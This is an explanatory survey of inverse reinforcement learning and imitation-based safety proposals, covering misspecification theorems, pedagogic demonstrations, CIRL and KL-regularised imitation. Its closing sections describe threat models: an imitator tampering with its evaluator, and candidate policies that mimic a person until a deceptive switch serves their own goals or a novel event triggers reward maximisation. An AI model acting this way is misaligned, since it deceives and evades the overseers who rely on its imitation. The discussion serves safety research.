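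Knowing how a person reaches decisions could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. We would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represents that probability.

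The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. If a shop shows the dieter persuasive adverts and the dieter buys more cake, the adverts may have told the dieter about something they wanted, or pushed them into acting against their own goals. A learner that treats every purchase as a sign of what people want cannot distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if such a learner assigns a small probability to a manipulated person really having the new goal, it may expect to do best by giving people goals that are very easy to satisfy.

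### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Practical IRL methods fix the planner in advance, which is a normative assumption. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how far the demonstrator can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward function is wrong. They studied the three most common behavioural models.

In the optimality model, the demonstrator never makes a mistake. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises the expected return plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by α.

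The table shows which errors in each model still let the learner infer a correct reward function, given unlimited data and the right dynamics and discount factor.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is usually ambiguous even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the best action is still the most likely one in every state | A wrong β only |
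| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong α only |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities.

The Boltzmann model's tolerance for other errors is more useful. Suppose a person chooses the best of three lunches 60% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 10%. No Boltzmann model with the true values would predict this, because it would have the person choose the worst lunch least often. The learner still identifies the best lunch, but it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

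Even this tolerance does not cover the dieter, who eats cake on 80% of the evenings when it is in the house. If refusing cake is better, the dieter's best action is not the most likely one. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that eating cake is better by ln 4, or about 1.39. Recording more evenings would make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

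All three models also need the right discount factor and dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor or dynamics cannot be sure of finding even the correct optimal policies. In a longer analysis published in 2024, they showed that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics may not give similar results either, contrary to what they had presumed earlier.

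A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer rewards that reverse the person's preference. In the bakery example, suppose the person's true discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.88. The person's choices imply that the bakery trip is worth 0.1 less than going straight home, so the learner accepts any rewards for which r₁ + 0.88r₂ − r₃ = −0.1. One solution is r₁ = −6.02, r₂ = 9 and r₃ = 2. With the true discount factor, these rewards make the bakery trip worth 0.08 more than going straight home, which the person prefers. A smaller error in the discount factor can also reverse the preference if r₂ is larger.

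Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong dynamics with an agent on a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to step right may slip and move diagonally up or down instead. Suppose it slips on 2% of steps, equally often to each side. One reward function gives 1 for any movement that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 99 for a diagonal one, and 1 for a straight step left and −99 for a diagonal one. Both give 0 for steps straight up or down.

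On the slippery grid, the average reward for trying to go right is 1 under both reward functions, since 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1. The two functions also give the same average reward for every other direction. If the grid is not slippery, however, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. A learner that wrongly believed the grid was slightly slippery could watch an agent going right and infer a reward for going left.

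Skalse and Abate measured such errors with a distance between reward functions that removes differences in scale and shaping before comparing them. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because tripling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences, while a very small reward function and its negative are numerically close but express opposite preferences. The distance runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. For all three standard models, they proved that any error in the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for any error in the discount factor wherever the agent's actions affect what happens next.

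These errors can go unnoticed as long as the reward function is used with the model that produced it. A planner with the same wrong discount factor or map will reproduce the person's behaviour in the same place, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the model. Google's learned penalty for the blocked road in Spokane cancelled a model error in this way.

Very small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to the wrong preference being inferred. Someone who chooses tea over coffee on 50.1% of mornings behaves almost exactly like someone who chooses coffee on 50.1%, but their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects every behavioural model in which small changes to the reward produce small changes in behaviour. A wrong inference would do the tea drinker little harm, so this result is less worrying than the ones about dynamics and discounting.

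### More realistic models of people

The obvious remedy is a more accurate behavioural model, and discounting is a good place to start. All three standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is t days away has a present value of A/(1 + t).

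Suppose eating cake is worth 10 at the time and refusing it is worth 18 a day later. With the cake on the table in the evening, eating has a value of 10 and refusing has a value of 18/2 = 9, so the dieter eats. A week earlier, the values were 10/8 = 1.25 and 18/9 = 2, so the dieter asked a flatmate not to buy cake. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because it compares 10 with 18γ however far away the evening is. A learner that assumes exponential discounting would have to explain the request in some other way, such as by a dislike of having cake in the house.

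Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods that infer the person's preferences together with biases of this kind. Other researchers look for the missing information by studying demonstrators whose goals are already known or who are trying to teach.

In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan ran IRL experiments with a range of models from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, they found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that partly improving the model could reduce those errors.

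This is compatible with the theorems, which describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. The most damaging examples often involve extreme rewards, such as 99 for an accidental diagonal step. On the bakery trip, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to γ′ changes the gap by (γ′ − 0.9)r₂. If the magnitude of r₂ is at most 3, a gap of −0.1 changes sign only if the discount factor is wrong by more than 0.033. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the learner can restrict the possible reward functions in advance. This restriction adds an assumption about what people want, and it helps only if that assumption is true.

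Even a perfect model of the dieter's discounting would not settle what the dieter wants. The hyperbolic model predicts both the request to the flatmate and the cake in the evening. Two helpers with this same model can act differently if they differ only in a normative assumption. One treats the discounting as a bias, compares 18 with 10 and hides the cake, while the other treats the discounting as part of what the dieter wants, compares 9 with 10 and serves the cake.

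## Demonstrators whose goals are known, or who mean to teach

Some learners, unlike the dieter's helpers, have independent evidence of a person's goal. If researchers pay someone to win a board game, they know the goal, so every weak move shows how that person goes wrong. A learner could study these errors and allow for them when it watches the same person pursue an unknown goal. Other demonstrators want the learner to understand them, so they choose actions that make their goal clear.

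### Learning the demonstrator's mistakes first

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the first approach with simulated demonstrators. Each moved around a random grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward, and its steps sometimes slipped sideways. One kind planned perfectly, and five had a bias: two forms of hyperbolic discounting, planning only a few steps ahead, and too much or too little confidence that a step would go as intended. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model.

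The method has two stages.

1. On 7,000 grids with known rewards, a neural network learns to plan as the demonstrator does. Its inputs are the map and the reward function, and its output is the demonstrator's policy.
2. On 1,000 grids with unknown rewards, the network stays fixed while the program adjusts the reward function until the network's output matches the observed policy.

The known rewards get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, provided the demonstrator plans in the same way on both sets of grids.

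Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the plans earned. The average across all twelve demonstrators was 89.5%. The figure was 79.7% when they trained the same kind of network to assume a Boltzmann demonstrator, and 67.0% when they trained it to assume an optimal one.

Learning the biases therefore helped, but a neural network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues also tried exact planning, assuming the demonstrator was optimal.

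| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assuming no mistakes | Planner learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| Plans a few steps ahead | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 8.7% | 79.2% |
| Plans a few steps ahead, with noise | 83.4% | 95.6% |

The exact planner did better with every noise-free demonstrator, even when its assumption was wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and an agent that knows where that square is can go there and stay. They concluded that approximate planning reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. With noisy demonstrators, however, the wrong assumption usually reduced performance more than approximate planning did.

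A second version of the method needs no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. This earned 86.4% on average. Without the initial training, the average fell to 2.6%, yet the model predicted more of the optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps (72.4%, compared with 63.6% with the initial training). Its planner and reward function explained the behaviour together, but the reward function was useless on its own.

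### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a two-part network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. Each training task includes recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards.

- The task encoder *f* reads all the recordings of a task and summarises them as a list of 256 numbers. It uses only what the recordings show, not the demonstrator's actions.
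- The reward network *g* takes this summary and any state *s*, and predicts the reward of that state.

Both parts train together to minimise the sum of

(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s))²

over the labelled states, where τ₁ to τ_N are the recordings. The encoder has to run only once for each new task, after which the reward network can score every state that the agent reaches. The labelled states need not appear in the recordings. The recordings identify the task, while the labels should cover everywhere the agent might go when it later trains on the inferred reward. MandRIL and PEMIRL also learn from many tasks, but they see no rewards and so need a behavioural model.

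The paper proves that with unlimited data this method is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other use of the same recordings would earn more on average. The proof uses two facts. First, the average minimizes squared error, so the network learns to output a state's average reward over all the tasks that could have produced the recordings. Second, a policy's return is a sum of rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward function also has the highest average return.

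Suppose a person waves a hand towards the sink. In 60% of the training tasks where someone made this wave, the mug belonged in the sink, and in the other 40% it belonged in the dishwasher next to it. Putting the mug in the right place is worth 10 and in the wrong one 0, while leaving it on the worktop is worth 7 in either case. The network predicts values of 6 for the sink, 4 for the dishwasher and 7 for the worktop, so the agent leaves the mug on the worktop. This is the best response to the ambiguous wave, even though the worktop was nobody's first choice in the training data.

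The theorem assumes that the network can represent these averages, that training finds the best fit, and that the labels cover the whole state space. Its most important assumption is that the new recordings come from the same distribution as the training recordings, so the demonstrators can behave strangely as long as they behave the same way in both.

One set of robot experiments shows why this condition matters. A simulated arm reached for the point *o* + α(*g* − *o*), where *g* is the goal and *o* is the middle of the workspace. With α = 1 it reached for the goal, and with α = −1 it reached for the goal's mirror image on the opposite side. A network can learn to infer the goal from the reach for any α except 0, where the arm reaches for the middle whatever the goal is. But a network trained with α = −1 would reward the agent for going to the opposite side if a person demonstrated by reaching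 straight for the goal.

In the hardest version, the arm drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93 for closeness to the goal when they only had to reach it, and 0.78 when they had to carry an object there. Agents with the true reward scored 0.96 and 0.90. The best imitation method scored −0.93 on the reaching task, which means it ended much further from the goal than it started.

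The paper also tests a version of the network that takes the demonstrator's whole policy as input, using Shah and colleagues' grids. This version did at least as well as their learned planner with all twelve demonstrators and came close to the maximum score. The result suggests that the earlier difficulty came from learning to plan and then working backwards through an imperfect planner, not from the idea of learning from known rewards.

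### Where the labels come from

The best robot results used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels. With 80 tasks and 1,000 labels each, the score in the hardest version fell to 0.79 for reaching and 0.27 for carrying. A network that predicted the goal's position instead of a reward needed far less data. It scored 0.76 for carrying after 80 tasks, partly because a small error in a position causes a small miss, while an agent can exploit a small error in a reward. However, someone has to know in advance that the goal is a position and hand-write a program to take the object there.

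A simulator calculated all the reward labels from an existing formula. For a goal that nobody can write down, people could score individual situations themselves. Eighty thousand scores might be enough for a simple task, and collecting them would be a large but possible job. Another option is to train the network on tasks with clear rewards and use it on tasks without them, but the theorem gives no guarantee that this will work. For example, someone who plans carefully when playing for points may still eat cake every evening. Whoever scores the dieter's evenings also has to decide whether the cake was a lapse, so the labels would include the normative assumption on which the two helpers differed.

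### Showing and doing

These results also show that behaviour can be informative without being good, as long as it varies with the goal. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a person next to a dangerous hole. A rational person steps away regardless of what they want, which reveals nothing about their preferences. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows an observer where that reward is.

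A teacher reveals the goal on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled the difference between performing a task and showing someone how to do it. An observer who sees a path *j* and assumes that the person is simply doing the task can use Bayes' theorem to work out P(R | j), the probability of each reward function R. Someone who is showing the task picks paths that lead this observer to the right answer:

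P_show(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α

If α = 0, the person picks a path at random, and as α grows, they become more likely to pick the clearest one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that must learn whether it may walk on a lawn. A person who is simply going somewhere keeps to the pavement if the grass is forbidden, and is equally likely to take either route if it is allowed. An observer who starts out thinking both rules equally likely puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 1/3 after seeing the person on the pavement, and at 1 after seeing them on the grass. With α = 1, someone who wants to show that the grass is allowed therefore walks on it 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, of the time instead of 50%.

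Ho and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half only had to reach the goal, while the others earned a bonus if a partner could work out the goal from their moves. For two of the goals, one route revealed the destination earlier than the other. Participants who were showing the goal to a partner took that route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

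In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants doing the task took efficient paths. Those showing how to do it made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes went in loops. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, still learned the rewards better from the participants who were showing it.

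Participants also did things the model had not predicted. For example, people who were showing swerved more often on the way to the third goal in the first experiment, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for it. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry meaning because both sides understand that the demonstrator is trying to communicate. A learner without this understanding could misread them. If it can assign any reward to a tile, it might infer from a loop over orange tiles that the person likes orange.

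In teaching, the extra information comes from the demonstrator's knowledge of what an observer might get wrong. A demonstrator can have this knowledge even when nobody can write the goal down. For example, a person can walk past a clean mug with a meaningful look without having a formula for a tidy kitchen. *Show or Tell?*, a study that used a cooperative teaching game, found that demonstrations are also more robust than language to differences in how the teacher and learner perceive their surroundings, although they are less likely to convey nuance. But the participants in these experiments only had to distinguish between a few possible goals. A teacher with a more complicated goal may not anticipate how the learner will misinterpret the demonstration.

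### When acting well is a poor way to teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled teaching and learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them, so if it learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it aims for the human to have coffee, not to drink any itself. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, with no separate reward for teaching or learning.

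In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out believing that θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, which expects expert behaviour, infers that θ is below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, the two are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the human values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less than before, and the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

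If θ is below a half, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The best point to switch is where these totals are equal, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A pure expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, because they benefit from doing so.

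They found the same effect in simulated navigation with 500 random reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that place was. A teaching demonstration also visited the other rewarding areas, and a robot that learned from it with maximum-entropy IRL did better when it started from a random square. The teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as moderately noisy. If it modelled the human as random, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it modelled the human as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

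The human in this game knows θ exactly, and both players know which values of θ are possible. The human must act on θ consistently and foresee what the robot will conclude, but does not have to write θ down. The optimal pair of policies also requires the two players to agree in advance on what each action will mean, which people who have never met the robot have not done.

### Mistaking a performer for a teacher

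If people do teach, a robot that expects teaching can draw stronger conclusions. In the lawn example, suppose a teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed. A robot that expects this and sees the person walk on the pavement will conclude that the grass is forbidden. If the person was simply going somewhere, this conclusion may be wrong.

Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to mistake a performer for a teacher or a teacher for a performer. Suppose the robot now has to cross the lawn itself. The penalty is 10 for walking on forbidden grass, 0 for walking on permitted grass, and 8 for going round. The average penalties are as follows.

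| | Person is teaching | Person is simply walking |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 4 | 6 |
| Robot expects ordinary walking | 5 | 5 |

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with shared rewards, mistaking a performer for a teacher never gives a better result than mistaking a teacher for a performer. The proof makes one change at a time and compares the results.

1. If the person is teaching, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that does not, because its behaviour is the best response to a teacher.
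2. If the robot expects ordinary behaviour, the person's teaching does no harm, because a teacher by definition does at least as well with this robot as a performer would.
3. If the person is performing, a robot that expects a performer does at least as well as one that expects a teacher.

The result follows from the second and third steps together, which require a teacher who actually helps and a robot whose model of the person is correct.

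Milli and Dragan then applied both kinds of learner to the paths from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the results were worst when the learner expected teaching from people who were only doing the task. But even when people were trying to teach, the learner that expected teaching was slightly less accurate than the one that did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching described only 70% of the people in the showing group better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations with this mixture, the learner that expected teaching fell to 90% accuracy but still did better than the other learner. People must therefore have departed from the model in further ways that nobody has identified.

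A model that predicts people's behaviour better would not necessarily infer their goals better. Milli and Dragan show that a model can become more accurate on actions that would reveal the goal under any model, while becoming less accurate on the few ambiguous actions where the inference depends on the model. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the version that predicted actions best also inferred useless rewards. Checking a behavioural model therefore requires cases where the true goal is known, which brings back the need for labels.

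### Several imperfect demonstrators

So far, each learner has watched one demonstrator or one kind of demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine demonstrations from several people who all fall short in different ways. Their method requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return is below the best possible return, and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

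Suppose Anna always takes the toll road, at a cost of 20x + 4y, and Ben always takes the free road, at a cost of 35x. If neither choice costs over 1 more than the best option, then 15x − 4y must be between −1 and 1. Each demonstrator rules out some reward functions that the other allows. But if the true costs are x = 0.2 and y = 0.25, the free road costs Ben 2 more than the toll road would, so the limit of 1 was wrong for him and the method has excluded the true reward function.

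Kim and colleagues proved that a varied enough group of demonstrators can reveal what optimal behaviour would be, even if no member comes close to it. In one test, a grid had 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. They scored the truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method. With maximum-entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including walking past portals they don't know about.

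They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five calculation tools. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five.

The method needs the limits as extra information, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate test data. The method also needs a policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators', to rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, which would satisfy every limit. Limits can be hard to set when nobody can write down the goal. A head chef, for example, may be able to tell that one cook is nearly as good as another, but would find it hard to express the difference as a number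 on the scale of an unknown reward.

### Choosing where to teach

A teacher can choose the environment as well as the actions. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, as it was on the ordinary trips to the bakery before the roadworks. Their algorithm first picks environments that rule out different reward functions. Within each one, it then picks the useful feedback that takes the least effort to give, which may be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction or an emergency stop. With the same budget, learners taught this way did better in new environments than learners whose feedback was spread evenly.

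With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function more than any other kind, because each one implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down further than demonstrations, because they can also rank two bad paths that no good demonstrator would take.

The algorithm chooses so well because it starts with the true reward function, as a list of weights on known features. This makes it useful for passing on a goal that someone has already specified, or for working out which environments are worth using. A person without such a list can still apply the idea roughly by showing the robot a clean mug as well as a used one, or by repeating the demonstration in someone else's kitchen.

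## Imitating a human as a safety proposal

Most of the learners described so far use demonstrations to find out what a person wants. Some AI safety researchers want to use demonstrations to limit what a capable agent will do. An agent that maximises a score may find loopholes in it, as the rubbish-collecting robot did. If the agent instead predicts what a trusted person would do and does that, it has no such score to exploit, and its behaviour stays within a range people already know.

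Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, presents the safety case for an agent that imitates a human in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, before arguing that the idea has a serious flaw. He calls this agent a "copycat" and says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". To define what a person would do in the agent's place, he imagines the person operating it by remote control. The agent learns to predict the person's commands from its own sensor readings.

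*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the same reasoning to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so we can't tell from history how many people would do it if they could. An accurate copy of an ordinary person would probably be unable to do it too, but then it would be safe partly because it lacked the ability.

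### When the agent cannot copy the person

Christiano objects that a machine may be better than people at some things and still be unable to reproduce what they do. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. The robot matches the person most closely by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly.

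A common measure of how far a policy π departs from another policy β is the KL divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/β(x))

If π is the robot and β is the person, a robot that always fails has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The divergence is infinite if the robot stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand trials, because the person has zero probability of doing that.

A comment under *What is narrow value learning?* describes a similar problem, in which a person uses two methods equally often but the agent has learned to predict only one of them in detail. Suppose a cook cracks half the eggs on the rim of a bowl and the other half in one hand. A cloned policy that has not mastered the one-handed method will still attempt it with about half the eggs, because the training loss penalises a policy that never does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can avoid this problem.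 It infers from the cook's behaviour that cracking eggs on the rim earns a decent reward, and a planner that accounts for its own poor grip will use the rim every time.

IRL could also let the robot stack the blocks slowly, if it inferred a reward for a finished tower. But the robot would then be maximising a score again, and the score may be wrong. Christiano considers maximisation a sensible fallback, but he also looked for a way to fix direct imitation.

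### Arthur, Hugh and Eva

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person should adapt to the machine. It describes a game with repeated rounds and three players. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI system learning the task, and Eva is a second AI system that evaluates them.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which came from Hugh.
3. Arthur adjusts his behaviour to look more like Hugh's.
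4. Hugh adjusts his behaviour to look more like Arthur's, but he must always complete the task.

The first three steps resemble generative adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent trains against a classifier. The fourth step solves the block-stacking problem. Once Hugh notices that Eva recognises him by his speed, he stacks the blocks slowly. Arthur can copy slow stacking, and can no longer pass for Hugh by knocking the pile over.

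The game works only if Eva can tell success from failure, and if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in ways she cannot tell apart. Christiano calls what they can both do indistinguishably their "intersection". It may be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but their intersection includes no way of moving.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares the game with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for matching a demonstrator's features. Eva corresponds to the step that looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator beats the learner, and Arthur to the step that finds the best policy for that reward. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star in a video game and Arthur cannot learn to. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, so Arthur may waste his time trying to get one when he could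 otherwise have matched Hugh's score. Hugh can fix this by no longer collecting stars.

Hugh has to understand what Eva relies on. He can see this from a short list of weights, but with a neural network he might need explanations from Eva or a lot of trial and error. He could also steer a computer-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the fine movements do not identify him.

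Only Hugh chooses actions in this game for their effects on the world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But Arthur still maximises Eva's mistakes, so the argument requires that Arthur cannot cause mistakes by other means, such as tampering with Eva.

After training, most of Arthur's actions would go ahead unchecked. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out an action, and Hugh would choose his own without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which of the two actions was Arthur's. Arthur would choose every action as if it were going to be checked.

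### Asking when the candidates disagree

An imitator can also ask for help when it is unsure what the person would do. DAgger has the demonstrator label states that the learner has already reached, and its guarantee assumes that the task can start again after a failure. That assumption would not hold for a driver who could not replace a crashed car. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for settings that never restart.

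1. It updates the probability of each candidate policy for the demonstrator, using the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. It ranks the candidates from most to least probable. It keeps a candidate if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates assigns.
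4. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and α is 0.05. The imitator drops the third, which would need at least 5% to stay. Suppose also that the first candidate brakes with probability 0.7 and steers with probability 0.3, while the second brakes with probability 0.4 and steers with probability 0.6. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.4, steers with 0.3 and asks with 0.3.

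If the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The imitator asks the demonstrator with probability θ, and the demonstrator might then choose that action, so an action the demonstrator takes with probability p happens with probability at most (1 + θ)p. In the example this bound is 1.3p. An action the demonstrator would never take remains impossible. Over a long run these factors can multiply, so the guarantee depends on questions becoming rare.

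Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true demonstrator stays among the remaining candidates at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. They also proved a limit on asking:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Here θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, θₜ must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may keep asking occasionally forever. The main guarantee follows from these results. Over any fixed period, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The guarantee requires the environment to respond to an action the same way whoever chose it.

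The bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true demonstrator stays in the set with 99% probability, but the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. An imitator that acted once a second could query the demonstrator at every step for 150 million years without exceeding that limit.

It did much better in a small simulation. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and no client left.

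The true travel agent was on the list of candidates, as the theorems require. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They also have no general method for choosing α, which depends on the unknown w.

Christiano raised a further difficulty in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen's post introducing the work. Suppose there are N equally likely candidates, only one of which is right, and N decisions that could be catastrophic. At one decision, which the imitator cannot identify in advance, all the wrong candidates give the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong candidate gives something other than the right action. The imitator has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

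Cohen thought this pattern unlikely in practice, because most wrong candidates would mispredict the person early on and a few observations would eliminate them. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method for people who always act the same way in the same situation. If the dangerous candidates have a combined prior probability of at most ε and the right one has at least δ, the method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

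Christiano accepted the sketch but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He worried about candidate programs that predict the person accurately until a wrong prediction would serve their own goals. Cohen expected such programs to be less probable than the one that always predicts accurately, because they must work out what the person would do and also decide when to predict something else. Christiano replied that a program can be simpler than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

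### Using an imitator to restrain an optimiser

An agent can also pursue a reward while paying a penalty for departing from an imitator, as developers have arranged when fine-tuning language models. If π₀ is the imitator's policy, r is the reward and λ is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior, π₀, on evidence supplied by the reward.

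An action with zero probability under π₀ also has zero probability under the agent's policy, but a small probability can become large. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator is slightly unsure and gives it a probability of 0.0001. If the action's reward is 10 higher than that of every alternative and λ = 1, the agent takes it 69% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this weakness is hard to remove. They consider an ideal imitator that gives some probability to every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, and more to explanations that can be written as shorter programs.

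1. Take any program that predicts the person well. Add an instruction to switch to maximising the reward once some event occurs that has never happened before.
2. If the addition takes 30 bits, the new program starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's probability, or about one part in a billion.
3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no recording of the person can lower that ratio.
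4. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most 30 bits from the imitator, however long it goes on acting.

More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that, as recordings accumulate, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

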